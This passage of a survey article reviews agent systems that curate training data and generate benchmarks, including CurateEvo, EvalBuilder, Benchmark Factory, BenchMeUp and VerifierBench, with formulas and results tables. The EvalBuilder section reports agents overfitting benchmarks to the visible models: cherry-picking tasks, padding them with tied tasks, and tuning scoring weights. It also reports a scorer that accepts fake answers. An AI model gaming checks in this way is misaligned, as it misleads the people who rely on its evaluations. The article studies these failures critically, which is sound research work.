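5. Revise it again to remove duplicates and shorten long sessions, while keeping examples of rare failures.
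6. Go back to the previous version if the changes don't improve the objective.

The objective balances performance against the amount of training data:

objective = performance − 0.3 × tanh(log(1 + turns) / log(100,001))

Here "turns" is the total number of steps across all training sessions, and tanh is a function that levels off as its input grows. Cutting the data from 100,000 turns to 50,000 lowers the tanh term from 0.762 to 0.735. Multiplied by 0.3, this drop becomes 0.008, so if performance runs from 0 to 1, the agent may halve the data as long as performance falls by less than 0.8 percentage points.

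Wang and colleagues compared CurateEvo with methods that follow a fixed procedure. The table shows results on three tool-use tests, with recordings that people had annotated. MUA-RL and EnvScaler used a model with eight billion parameters, and the methods in the other rows used one with four billion.

| Method | ACEBench-Agent | BFCL-V4 | τ²-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No curation | 32.1 | 13.8 | 26.8 |
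| MUA-RL | 53.3 | 42.6 | 32.8 |
| EnvScaler | 50.4 | 47.6 | 37.9 |
| FunReason-MT | 45.7 | 50.3 | 30.2 |
| CurateEvo | 56.7 | 52.4 | 41.9 |
| CurateEvo without memory | 53.9 | 49.3 | 39.6 |

CurateEvo beat the best competing score on each test by an average of 3.2 points, and by 2.7 when the recordings came from ordinary users. Without the memory bank, the 3.2-point lead shrinks to 0.4 and the 2.7-point lead becomes a 0.5-point deficit. If the competing methods had no memory bank, most of CurateEvo's advantage came from notes that the model consulted during the test rather than from better training data. The model still kept up with MUA-RL and EnvScaler at half their size, which is impressive.

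Responding to failures mattered much more than reducing the data. Omitting the revisions based on failures lowered the average score by about 7 points, while omitting the reductions lowered it by a little over 1.

CurateEvo separates diagnosis from testing better than Cura 1T does, because it diagnoses failures from recorded sessions and takes its final scores from three separate benchmarks. Wang and colleagues state that the evolution process never used these benchmarks. However, the development averages they report, which rise from 24.2 to 50.3, are identical to the averages of the test scores in the table. They also chose the weight of 0.3 because it gave the best average performance, apparently on the same three benchmarks. Such tuning couldn't explain a gain of 26 points over no curation, but it could account for part of a three-point lead. All three benchmarks measure tool use, so they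 can't show whether the model got worse at anything else.

### When the diagnosis is wrong

All of these loops depend on finding out why a model failed, and a language model's explanation may be wrong. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *ImproveAnyTask* that such mistakes are frequent and waste much of the training budget. In one run, an agent noticed that 4% of the model's answers were cut off at the length limit and trained it to write shorter ones. Accuracy fell, and even correcting every cut-off answer would have raised it by at most 4 percentage points.

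Their system tests a suspected cause before any training. If the agent blames the length limit, it raises the limit and runs the failed questions again. If it suspects a missing ability, it can sample up to eight answers per question to see whether a correct one ever appears. Only a correct answer counts as a recovery, so a longer answer that is still wrong doesn't. The agent tries each test on up to 32 failed questions, and may also check up to 16 that the model had answered correctly, in case the change causes new errors. It then works on the cause with the largest measured impact:

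impact = sum of (weight of question × recovered)

"Recovered" is 1 if the answer became correct and 0 otherwise. Suppose 20 failures involve long answers, and only 2 of them recover with a higher limit. Suppose 8 involve bad formatting, and 6 of them recover with a clearer prompt. If all questions have equal weight, the agent works on formatting first, although long answers are the more common symptom.

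Repeated sampling finds abilities that the model almost has, so this measure can miss facts that the model lacks entirely. When a fact is missing, all eight answers will probably be wrong and the measured impact will be zero, even though teaching the fact would help. The radiotherapy question could easily have been such a case.

The system also estimates, before training, whether new data will cause forgetting. It takes a small sample of each candidate dataset and calculates the direction in which training on it would push the model's weights. It compares this direction with one that would correct the failures and with others that would preserve existing skills:

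score = similarity to the correction + worst conflict with an existing skill

Similarity runs from −1 to 1, and a conflict is a negative similarity. Suppose dataset A has a similarity of 0.30 to the correction but −0.12 to an existing skill, while dataset B has 0.25 and no conflict. B ranks higher because it scores 0.25, while A scores 0.30 − 0.12 = 0.18. When the agent finds a conflict, it can add older examples that the model already answers correctly, starting at 10% of the mixture. These examples serve the same purpose as Cura's anchors.

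Yao and colleagues tested the system's parts on six tasks, running each setting twice. The full system averaged 58.99%. The average fell to 51.87% when the agent relied on its own judgment instead of the whole diagnosis procedure, and to 56.91% when causes were ranked by how common they were instead of by recoveries. The 7-point drop supports careful diagnosis in general, but the 2-point drop is the better measure of what counting recoveries adds.

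In these experiments, Yao and colleagues used about 15% of each benchmark for diagnosis and for choosing checkpoints, and based the final scores on the rest, which they hid from the agent. Across 13 tasks, the base version of Qwen3.5-4B gained an average of 17.45 percentage points on the hidden questions, so training data based on one set of failures can help with questions the agent never saw. Some diagnosis sets were very small, with only five questions for AIME 2025. The hidden questions also share the format and style of the visible ones, so part of the gain may be specific to the benchmark. Each run trained a model for one task and tested it only on that task, so the results don't show whether it got worse at others.

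Yao and colleagues also describe runs in which narrow data lowered accuracy within a single task. In a longer experiment on following precise instructions, the model reached 74.72% accuracy after training on a broad mixture of 69,900 examples. The agent then trained it on about 36,000 examples, most of which targeted specific errors, and accuracy fell. The agent went back to the earlier model, kept the full mixture and added the targeted examples to it. Later rounds, which also taught the model to check its own answers, raised accuracy to 85.18%. A final round aimed at exact counting and word choice lowered it to 83.00%.

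Training data can also contain too few corrections relative to answers the model already gets right. On SuperGPQA, a test of graduate-level knowledge, the instruction-tuned model fell from 49.78% to 47.77% after three unsuccessful attempts. In one attempt, 89.1% of the 15,000 training examples repeated answers the model already got right. In the next, the agent used only 1,000 examples and raised the share of corrections to 80%, but this also failed. Yao and colleagues suggest forgetting and a poor match between the data and the test as possible reasons.

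## EvalBuilder: whether a generated benchmark ranks models as a costly one does

An agent that writes a benchmark can't judge its questions by how much a model improves after training on them, because benchmark questions aren't supposed to be used for training. It can use the scores of existing models instead. AutoBencher, from 2024, searches for questions that are hard and that separate models. EvalBuilder, from October 2026, tests whether a cheap new benchmark ranks models in the same order as an expensive established one.

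### AutoBencher's search for hard topics

Li, Kaiyom and colleagues (2024), in *AutoBencher*, treated benchmark writing as a search over topics. GPT-4 proposes a topic, reads Wikipedia articles about it and writes 50 questions with answers. For mathematics, it writes code that computes each answer. Other models then attempt the questions without the articles or the code. Three formulas score the topic:

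- difficulty = 1 − accuracy of the best model
- separability = average distance of the models' accuracies from their mean
- novelty = 1 − rank correlation between the models' accuracies and those predicted from earlier benchmarks

Rank correlation measures how closely two orderings agree, from 1 for identical to −1 for reversed. The search maximizes novelty + difficulty + 10 × separability among topics that pass a test of importance, which for most subjects is having a Wikipedia article with at least 500,000 views. If three models score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 on a topic, its difficulty is 0.1 and its separability is 0.2, so the difficulty and separability terms add up to 2.1. If the models score 0.50, 0.45 and 0.40, the topic is much harder, but the two terms add up to only about 0.83.

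Over eight rounds, GPT-4 receives the accuracy on earlier topics before proposing the next five. In history, the best model's error rate rose from 10.3% on existing questions to 44.0% on the generated ones. A version that proposed topics without earlier scores, but still kept the best by the same formula, reached 25.7%, so the feedback helped beyond allowing repeated tries. The Wikipedia articles also mattered, since without them the best models answered every economics question correctly.

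### What a search for difficulty gets wrong

A question may look hard only because its reference answer is wrong. Human reviewers found errors in about 5% of AutoBencher's questions overall and about 7% of its history questions. The best model got 44% of the history questions wrong, so faulty answers can explain at most about a sixth of its failures, and most of the difficulty there is real. But reviewers mainly checked whether the answer agreed with Wikipedia, which doesn't guarantee that the question makes sense. One sample question asks for the carbon isotope ratio of buried organic matter "below normal" and expects the answer "2.0 to 2.5% below normal". Li and colleagues consider human checks necessary before anyone relies on such a benchmark.

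Questions written by people have the same problem. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test across many disciplines. They confirmed only 668 as correct in their original form, repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on the revised version, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions whose wording or answer had been wrong.

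Selecting for difficulty can also change how a benchmark ranks models. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, filtered four existing tests by removing the examples that a chosen model found easy, and repeated this with 18 different models as the filter. On one test of whether a sentence follows from another, most models had scored 80 to 90%. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, and nearly all fell within ten points of one another, so a few lucky answers could change the order. The model used as the filter usually dropped several places. The remaining examples were also the ones on which human annotators disagreed most.

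AutoBencher's separability term discourages such bunching. Its novelty term rewards rankings that differ from earlier ones, but a faulty test can produce a different ranking as easily as a revealing test can. EvalBuilder instead rewards agreement with an existing ranking.

### The task EvalBuilder sets

*EVALBUILDER* (Zhu, Zhang et al., 2026) gives an agent up to 16 hours to write roughly 50 new tasks and a program to score the answers. The new benchmark has to rank models as a reference benchmark does, either SWE-bench Verified (500 software repair tasks) or Terminal-Bench 2.1 (89 command-line tasks). Both references require a model to work as an agent for many steps, whereas the new tasks need only a written answer.

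The generated benchmark has to rank ten models. The agent can query seven of them, called the visible models, and receives their reference scores and records of their work on the reference tasks. The other three, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K2.6, are held out. The agent doesn't see their scores or records, and the query system rejects requests for these models.

The agent first studies the records, writes tasks, collects the visible models' answers and scores them. An evaluation program then reports how well the resulting ranking and scores match the reference. The agent looks for pairs of models in the wrong order, tasks on which every model gets the same score, and answers with doubtful grades. It then rewrites tasks or scoring rules and runs the evaluation again. The system saves each version of the tasks with its scoring program, so the agent can return to an earlier one. At the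 end, the agent submits either one version or a combination of tasks from several.

The instructions forbid agents from copying reference tasks or changing the reference scores. As the main safeguard, the researchers' system runs all ten models on the final tasks again after submission and scores the new responses with the submitted program. An agent therefore gains nothing by inventing responses or keeping only convenient ones. But nobody checks that the scoring program is sound.

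### Four ways to compare two sets of scores

Pairwise accuracy is the share of model pairs that the new benchmark puts in the same order as the reference:

pairwise accuracy = correctly ordered pairs / pairs with different reference scores

A tie on the new benchmark counts as an error. Ten models form 45 pairs, 21 with only visible models and 24 with at least one held-out model. Ties in the reference reduce the number of pairs for SWE-bench Verified to 42. A random ordering gets half the pairs right on average. Spearman's rank correlation instead compares the complete orderings, so putting the best model last lowers the correlation more than swapping two neighbors.

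The other measures concern the scores themselves:

bias = average of (new score − reference score)

spread = standard deviation of new scores / standard deviation of reference scores

A bias of 0 means the new scores are right on average. A spread of 1 means the new benchmark separates models as much as the reference does, and a spread below 1 means it compresses the differences.

Suppose three models have reference scores of 0.60, 0.62 and 0.64, and two new benchmarks score them as follows.

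| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Average error | Bias | Spread | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.64 | | | | |
| First benchmark | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.027 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Second benchmark | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.32 | −0.32 | 5 | 1 |

The first benchmark has scores close to the reference, with perfect bias and spread, but it ranks every pair of models in the wrong order. The second has scores that are far too low and too far apart, but it ranks the models correctly. In the study, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's benchmark for SWE-bench Verified resembled the first. It had the smallest average error of the ten, 0.030, but ordered only 43% of pairs correctly.

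### Results on fresh responses

Five agents each built one benchmark per reference.

| Reference and agent | All pairs | Visible pairs | Pairs with a held-out model | Rank correlation | Bias | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Terminal-Bench 2.1** | | | | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.689 | 0.619 | 0.750 | 0.467 | −0.207 | 0.641 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.622 | 0.667 | 0.583 | 0.297 | +0.134 | 0.877 |
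| GLM-5.2 | 0.489 | 0.381 | 0.583 | 0.042 | +0.277 | 0.263 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.467 | 0.524 | 0.417 | −0.055 | +0.158 | 0.057 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.444 | 0.571 | 0.333 | −0.176 | +0.336 | 0.121 |
| **SWE-bench Verified** | | | | | | |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.619 | 0.550 | 0.682 | 0.288 | +0.079 | 0.202 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.595 | 0.500 | 0.682 | 0.588 | +0.222 | 0.265 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.571 | 0.550 | 0.591 | 0.190 | −0.060 | 0.985 |
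| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.429 | 0.550 | 0.318 | 0.137 | +0.018 | 0.428 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.405 | 0.700 | 0.136 | −0.193 | −0.173 | 3.906 |

The best of the ten generated benchmarks ordered only 31 of 45 pairs of models correctly, so none of them could replace the reference. Five did worse than chance, and the average pairwise accuracy was 0.533.

Six of the ten shrank the differences between models to less than half their size on the reference. Short tasks are often too easy to separate strong models. In Claude Opus 4.7's first version for SWE-bench Verified, all seven visible models got full marks on 42 of 50 tasks. For Terminal-Bench, DeepSeek-V4-Pro dealt with this by switching to unusual tasks, such as writing programs that print their own code or avoid vowels. Its spread of 0.877 was the closest to 1 on that reference, though these tasks have little in common with ordinary command-line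 work.

### Overfitting to the visible models

While building their benchmarks, several agents reached much higher visible pairwise accuracy on saved answers than they did on fresh ones. The table compares the two.

| Agent and reference | Saved answers | Fresh answers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, SWE-bench Verified | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, SWE-bench Verified | 0.80 | 0.50 |
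| GLM-5.2, SWE-bench Verified | 0.75 | 0.55 |

The models are the same in both columns, so unfamiliar models can't explain the drop. The agents had fitted their benchmarks partly to one particular set of answers, which is easy to do by accident with seven models. A benchmark that ordered the models at random would get at least 16 of 21 pairs right about 7% of the time, so an agent that tries dozens of variants will probably find a few that look good by luck.

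DeepSeek-V4-Flash went furthest in this direction, searching a larger pool for tasks whose scores matched the reference ranking and keeping nine. The system rejected that version because a benchmark needs at least 40 tasks, so the agent added 31 on which all the visible models scored the same, which left the ranking unchanged. The agent identified its reliance on a narrow core and tried broader sets, but returned to the narrow core when they lowered its visible accuracy.

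GLM-5.2 tuned the scoring instead. Its executable tests covered only 30 of its 50 tasks, so it combined them with a judge's opinion of whether the code works and simple checks of the answer's structure. It tried seven sets of weights and chose 55% for tests, 20% for the judge and 25% for structure, which gave a visible accuracy of 0.75. Most of the alternatives gave 0.70, a difference of one pair of models out of the 20 visible pairs. The agent then added a second judge, tried eight more combinations and chose 45%, 30% and 25%. The two judges, GLM-5.2 and MiniMax-M3, were also among the models being ranked, which adds the risk that each favors its own answers.

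Combining several signals is a sensible way to score open-ended work. But EvalBuilder chooses the weights using the same few models and answers on which it measures success, which can inflate the result. Hu and Tang found the same inflation when loops for rewriting instructions reused a small set of test items.

The benchmark that DeepSeek-V4-Pro generated for SWE-bench Verified ordered 70% of the pairs of visible models correctly, but only 3 of the 22 pairs that included a held-out model. Random ordering would average 11. Zhu and colleagues don't identify the cause, which could be a scoring rule that favored the visible models' style of answer or a technical fault in handling the held-out models' responses.

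### Scoring programs that don't check the answer

A benchmark can rank models fairly well without measuring the intended skill. GPT-5.4 had the best pairwise accuracy on SWE-bench Verified with a scoring program that checks for keywords, signs of code and tests, and a suitable length. The researchers found that the program also gave high scores to fake answers made of the right keywords, an empty function and padding. If developers used this benchmark to guide training, a model could raise its score without learning to program. The held-out test was also weaker in this run because requests for the visible model Kimi-2.5 actually went to Kimi-K2.6, one of the three held-out models.

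Some of GPT-5.4's Terminal-Bench tasks had no working scoring rule. One task is to write a function that merges overlapping intervals. It comes with a reasonable reference answer, but the scoring program never uses it. The program gives 0.1 to every answer that isn't blank, and all ten models received that score. A simple check would catch such tasks by scoring one good answer and one useless answer to each task and rejecting the task if the scores are equal.

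Claude Opus 4.7's program for SWE-bench Verified has a subtler flaw that undermines the fresh responses. It stores a judge's earlier verdicts by task and model name, and applies them without checking whether the answer has changed. Some of these verdicts lower a visible model's score, but held-out models have no stored verdicts and so aren't penalized this way. This could inflate the benchmark's accuracy on pairs with a held-out model if the held-out models are stronger than most of the visible ones. The benchmark gave the three held-out models the same score, so it got all three pairs among them wrong. Its 15 correct pairs all compare a held-out model with a visible one.

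Claude Opus 4.7 is also one of the held-out models, so in its two runs it wrote tasks that helped rank itself. Its results were the best overall, but they are not a clean test of how well its benchmarks rank new models.

### What ten models can settle

The top score of 0.689, or 31 of 45 pairs of models ordered correctly, is weak evidence that any agent succeeded. The pairs aren't independent, since a benchmark that wrongly puts the best model last gets nine pairs wrong through one mistake. If the 45 pairs were separate coin tosses, the chance of getting at least 31 right would be about 1%. For a random ordering of ten models, the chance is about 8%, and the best of ten random orderings would get at least 31 right more often than not.

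Zhu and colleagues suggest that agents that are better at coding and research also tend to be better at building benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest rank correlation on both references, which gives this some support. But GPT-5.4 came first in pairwise accuracy on one reference and fell below chance on the other. Each agent had only one session per reference, so we can't tell how much its results would vary between sessions.

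The saving in evaluation time is also uncertain, because the researchers estimated it rather than measuring it directly. Building each benchmark took about 4.5 to 16 hours, so the new benchmarks save time overall only if people reuse them for many models.

The study compares the agents only with one another, not with simpler ways to save money, such as running 50 randomly chosen tasks from SWE-bench Verified or selecting existing cheap questions. *PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) took the second approach. It used the scores of known models to pick 100 questions from 19 existing tests and to fit a formula that predicts results on an expensive benchmark. Holding out each of 14 models in turn, it ordered 78.5% of pairs correctly for SWE-bench Verified. Generated questions have yet to match that figure, although the comparison isn't direct, because *PACE* tested different models from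 EvalBuilder's and had 13 to learn from each time instead of seven.

Song and colleagues expect *PACE* to have larger errors for models unlike those used to build it. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, tested 11 methods of predicting a model's full score from at most 50 questions. Most worked well for models similar to those whose full scores were known. When the new models were stronger than all the known ones, most methods did no better than averaging scores on a random sample of questions. Developers most need a cheap benchmark for these stronger models, so the held-out pairs are the more important column in EvalBuilder's results.

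The reference rankings are imperfect as well. Terminal-Bench 2.1 is so small that a second run could reverse the order of two close models. SWE-bench Verified has deeper faults. In an audit of 138 problems that one of its models often failed, OpenAI found serious flaws in 59.4%, or about 16% of the whole benchmark (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). Many had tests that reject correct solutions. Leading models could also reproduce some of the original fixes from memory. A new benchmark without these faults might rank models more accurately than the reference and score lower because its ranking differs.

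A cleaner reference benchmark is hard to find. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken. *Benchmark Factory* (Shahidi and Poon, 2026) uses known rankings in a less demanding way, requiring only that a new benchmark put models of clearly different strength in the right order.

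## Benchmark Factory, BenchMeUp, VerifierBench and Bloom: checking generated tests

The agents in EvalBuilder had an established benchmark to imitate, but often none exists. A company that wants to know which coding agent works best on its private code can't look up the right ranking, and it has no answer key showing which generated tasks are sound. Developers then have to rely on indirect checks. They can check whether known models rank in a plausible order, re-run each task in a clean environment, test the scoring program on right and wrong answers, or look for contradictions between the parts of a task.

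### Benchmark Factory: known models as the yardstick

Benchmark Factory, which Shahidi and Poon developed at Meta, turns a company's past code changes into tasks. Each task gives a coding agent the title and summary of a change that engineers merged, along with the code from before the change. A judge, GPT-5.5, compares the agent's solution with the real change and scores it from 0 to 100. The solution passes if its score reaches a set threshold.

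A separate agent builds the benchmark. It writes the query that selects suitable changes, has four Claude models attempt about 120 tasks, and checks two conditions:

- stronger model's pass rate − weaker model's pass rate ≥ 0.05
- 0.10 ≤ each model's pass rate ≤ 0.85

Shahidi and Poon call these conditions label-free anchors, because nobody has to label individual tasks as good or bad. People still supply the expected order of the models. For most of the benchmarks, Claude Opus 4.7 had to rank first and Opus 4.5 last, with Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 between them in either order.

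For one group of developers, Opus 4.7 passed 70% of the first set of tasks and Sonnet 4.6 passed 68%, which was too close. The agent rewrote its query to find larger changes, covering three to six files and at least 50 lines. This replaced 81 of the 96 tasks it was using for the check, and Opus then passed 67% and Sonnet 59%.

An agent that keeps revising a benchmark until the models rank in the expected order may fit the benchmark to those models. To limit this, the agent has to try repairs in a fixed sequence, starting with those that give it the least room to tailor the result. It first changes the query, then changes how it presents the tasks, then fixes technical faults, then fixes individual defective tasks, and adjusts the pass threshold last. The judge and the expected ranking stay fixed unless outside evidence justifies a change. The system normally sets aside a fifth of the tasks,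 which must not influence any repair, and a person reviews every acceptance.

Some of these rules came from an early mistake. Opus 4.5 scored 0% because its model identifier was invalid. The agent took the score to mean that the model was weak and lowered the pass threshold from 80 to 60, which left three of the models within 1.2 percentage points of one another. Shahidi and Poon later retracted that benchmark's acceptance. The agent now has to check that a model ran properly before interpreting its score.

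### Unseen models and deliberately broken benchmarks

The finished benchmarks should also rank models that played no part in building them. Shahidi and Poon froze five benchmarks, drew about 550 more tasks and made two comparisons whose outcomes they had predicted. GPT-5.5 passed 65.8% of the tasks and the older GPT-5.4 passed 60.5%. Opus 4.7 passed 60.6% at high reasoning effort and 54.4% at low effort. If there were no real difference, gaps this large in the predicted direction would occur less than 1% of the time. GPT-5.5 was also the judge, so it may have favored its own work in the first comparison. The second comparison avoids this problem because it tests the same Claude model at two effort levels.

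Both results combine all five benchmarks. A team that used only its own benchmark would have too few tasks to detect a gap of five or six points reliably.

Shahidi and Poon also deliberately broke the benchmark to check whether it would fail the two conditions. They changed the judging on 52 tasks in several ways and built a separate set of 57 tasks from trivial code changes.

| Set-up | Pass rates of the four models | Condition that failed |
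|---|---|---|
| Real judge | 64–73% | Order |
| Trivial code changes | 91–95% | Order and difficulty |
| Judge compares with the wrong solution | 0% | Order and difficulty |
| Judge reads only the agent's own report | 90–96% | Difficulty |
| Judge has no reference solution | 90–100% | Difficulty |
| Score depends only on length | 54–65% | Order |
| Pass threshold of 10 out of 100 | 98–100% | Difficulty |

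The real judge also failed, because two pairs of models differed by only one task. Before scoring this small sample, Shahidi and Poon had set a looser rule for it that also uses the models' average scores. The real judge's averages were in the right order for all five pairs that had an expected order. It passed under this rule, and all the faulty judges still failed.

A correct order is weak evidence on its own. The judge that read only the agent's report, and no code, also gave average scores that put all five pairs in the right order. That judge failed only the difficulty condition, and would have met it with a pass threshold of 94. This is a good reason to make the threshold the last thing the agent may change.

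In another test, Shahidi and Poon shuffled results among four runs so that no true order remained. Random sets of 96 tasks met both conditions in at most 1.4% of simulated searches with five tries each. The real agent, however, studies the results and chooses a repair rather than drawing tasks at random, which gives it more opportunity to produce the expected order. The comparisons with unseen models are therefore better evidence against overfitting.

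### Vague tasks and true surprises

Neither condition detects a fault that affects all models equally. Three engineers reviewed 30 tasks from the accepted benchmarks, with one engineer per task, and rated 15 as good, 9 as acceptable and 6 as poor. They also rated 58 of the judge's verdicts and found 40 correct, 13 arguable and 5 wrong. In all five wrong verdicts, the judge had failed a solution for leaving out details that the task never mentioned. Such a task lowers every model's score, so the models can still be ranked correctly.

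A more basic problem is that the expected ranking of the models may be wrong. If an older model really were better at one team's code, an agent that enforced the usual ranking would keep changing the tasks until the results no longer showed it.

Something like this may have happened in one of the five groups. The model expected to come last beat a middle-tier model in two rounds and on the tasks set aside. Together, these results had about a 5% probability of arising by chance, so they are suggestive but not conclusive. Shahidi and Poon rejected the benchmark. Their next attempt covered more of the group's code but left out the model that had done unexpectedly well, so they never found out whether the result was real.

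They handled another surprising result better. When Sonnet 4.6 did at least as well as Opus 4.6 under three judges and a check that ran the code, they put the two models in the same tier instead of changing the tasks. Outside evidence like this is the main protection against discarding a true result. Without it, an accepted benchmark is more useful for comparing new tools than for testing whether the usual model ranking holds on a company's code.

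### BenchMeUp: running each task again from scratch

*BenchMeUp* (Bouzenia and Pradel, 2026) starts from a researcher's written description of the desired benchmark. One description specifies real bugs in popular Java projects, each with a test that fails before the fix and passes after it. A language model turns the description into exact rules, for example defining "popular" as at least 100 GitHub stars. Search agents then look for candidates, and construction agents turn them into tasks with scripts that install, build and test the software.

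At each stage of construction, the system runs the agent's scripts in a fresh container, an isolated environment with nothing left over from the agent's work. If the scripts fail, the system returns the failure to the agent, which must fix it before continuing. Of the 198 completed tasks, 108 had failed this check at least once. The most common cause was a build that depended on something the agent had installed or left behind. The average task took 36 minutes and cost $0.79 in model use.

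All 198 tasks had passed replay by the end, but Bouzenia and Pradel checked them against their sources and specifications and found 18 (9%) invalid. Ten came from the wrong kind of source or broke a condition in the specification, such as a minimum number of merged changes in the project. Two had commands that didn't work, and six didn't produce the expected outcome.

Bouzenia and Pradel also inspected 40 tasks by hand and judged three invalid. In two, the agent had written its own description of the problem instead of using the original report. In the third, the test exercised code unrelated to the reported problem. Six of the 40 tasks had a flaw in the command that decides whether a solution is correct. In one of them, a solver could mark the test as skipped, and the command would accept the solution because no test had failed. Replay can't expose such flaws, because a flawed command gives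 the same result in every container.

Tasks can also stop working after they pass. Existing software tools could run 189 of the 196 tasks in the final package. Some of the other seven broke because outside software they depended on had changed since the tasks were built.

Bouzenia and Pradel also gave the same specifications to Codex, which delivered 200 tasks at $0.07 each. Only 10 met all the criteria, so a valid task cost about $1.40, compared with about $0.87 for BenchMeUp. Part of the difference may be due to the models, since Codex ran on the cheap model that BenchMeUp used for construction, while BenchMeUp also used Claude Opus 5 for searching and planning. But Codex lost the most tasks to build failures, which replay is designed to fix. Of its 91 unique, complete tasks that fit the specification, 61 would not build in a clean environment.

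### VerifierBench: programs that reject right answers

A command that accepts a skipped test is a faulty verifier. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures how well agents write verifiers in general. The agent receives a task's instruction and environment, but not the official verifier, and writes its own. The researchers then run the agent's verifier on solutions the agent has never seen. The 222 tasks come with 1,566 correct solutions, including unusual but valid approaches, and 3,427 incorrect ones, of which 798 are attempts to trick the verifier.

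To check their own answer key, the researchers first ran the official verifiers repeatedly on every solution to 267 tasks from existing benchmarks. They also changed one part of an official verifier at a time, to confirm that at least one solution would expose the change. They dropped 45 tasks because the original benchmark's verifier or answer key was faulty. These included all 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, 35 of which were dropped because the program that read the test results counted skipped tests as passes. People had built and used Terminal-Bench, so the flaw in BenchMeUp's commands is not limited to generated tests.

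The score combines two percentages, each averaged over tasks:

score = right solutions accepted + wrong solutions rejected − 100

A verifier that accepts everything scores 100 + 0 − 100 = 0, and so does one that rejects everything. A perfect verifier scores 100. The table shows the top four and the lowest of 19 models in a common harness.

| Model | Right solutions accepted | Wrong solutions rejected | Score |
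|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-astra | 67.4% | 94.6% | 62.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.7% | 86.3% | 54.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 70.2% | 83.2% | 53.4 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 56.8% | 96.0% | 52.9 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini | 21.1% | 89.5% | 10.6 |

All 19 models were better at rejecting wrong solutions than at accepting right ones. Scores also depended on the harness. Opus 4.8 scored 66.2 in Claude Code, the best result in the study, while all four GPT models tested in Codex scored lower there than in the common harness.

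How often the models' verifiers accepted correct solutions depended heavily on the kind of task. On average, they accepted 79% when the task was to call the right functions, 40% when it was to change code, and 28% when the verifiers had to judge a series of actions or its effect on a simulated environment, such as a customer's account.

Most false rejections came from verifiers that rejected every solution. In a separate set of runs with GPT-6-astra, 68 to 75 of the 222 verifiers did this, and they accounted for over 93% of the false rejections. The remaining verifiers must have accepted more than 90% of correct solutions on average. For this model at least, testing each verifier on one known correct solution would expose most of the bad ones, but the agent would have to solve the task to get that solution.

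In one task, the agent had to write a verifier for a bank employee's work on a credit card application. The verifier's list of permitted actions left out looking up the customer's past disputes, which the task allowed. All nine correct solutions included this harmless lookup, so the verifier rejected them all.

Yin and colleagues traced 16 faulty verifiers to conditions the task didn't impose. In eight cases, the agent had tested its verifier only on solutions that happened to meet the extra condition. In the other eight, the agent had never seen a correct solution pass, but delivered the verifier anyway. The researchers chose these cases to explain known failures, so the even split doesn't indicate how common each mistake is.

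More reasoning didn't help much. At high effort, GPT-6-astra's score rose by 0.5 points in one harness and fell by 1.3 in another. In the common harness, the agent also used up its 20 permitted test runs on 77 of 127 tasks, up from 4. On most of the customer service tasks, including the banking ones, it had no test runs left when it first wrote the verifier. Yin and colleagues suggest reserving some runs for testing the finished verifier on valid variations, though they haven't measured how much this would help.

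In training, a verifier that rejects every solution does little harm beyond wasting the task, because a difficulty filter discards tasks that the student never passes. But a task whose verifier rejects only some correct solutions can get through the filter, as could happen in AutoDataBench.

### Looking for contradictions within a task

Some faults can be found without running anything. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave language models each task's instruction, reference solution, scoring script and software environment in a single request. The models compared the four and listed possible defects with evidence, and a person then reviewed the list.

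ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data analysis tasks, had already gone through several rounds of expert review, but the audit found 12 defects that the benchmark's creators confirmed. In one task, the reference solution used a different data file from the one named in the instruction. In another, the instruction specified molecules in SMILES, a text code for chemical structures, but the scoring script checked for drug names, so a solver who followed the instruction would fail.

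The audit produced this list of 12, so the list can't show how many defects the method misses. Fifty bioinformatics tasks in BIXBench provide a better test, because experts had independently revised 17 of them, fixing 24 problems. Five models together identified 20 of the 24, while the best single model, Claude Opus 4.6, identified 13. The models also found a defect that the experts had not corrected, in which one reference solution dropped two samples although the instruction didn't mention this.

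The five-model audit cost $14.38 but produced 383 findings, many of them duplicates or minor points. Tu and colleagues took less than an hour to sort the 272 findings that didn't match an expert's correction. They considered 24 of these, covering five distinct problems, strong candidates for real defects. The models' confidence ratings are not calibrated, so a person still has to do this sorting.

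The audit's main weakness is that it can miss an error shared by all the parts, such as a wrong scientific method that appears in the instruction, the solution and the scoring script. It is good at finding incomplete instructions, which were the fault it found most often in BIXBench and the main fault that Benchmark Factory's two conditions missed. The two methods would therefore work well together.

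### Bloom: tests of behavior

Many behaviors can't be checked by running a program. One is sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them when they are wrong. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, present an open-source tool from Anthropic that generates tests for any behavior a researcher describes. It has four stages:

1. **Understanding:** An agent reads the description and any example conversations, then explains what the behavior looks like and why it matters.
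2. **Ideation:** The agent writes scenarios, each with a situation, a simulated user and instructions for the tested model.
3. **Rollout:** An agent plays the user and simulates any tools, adapting to the model's replies until the behavior appears or the conversation reaches its maximum length.
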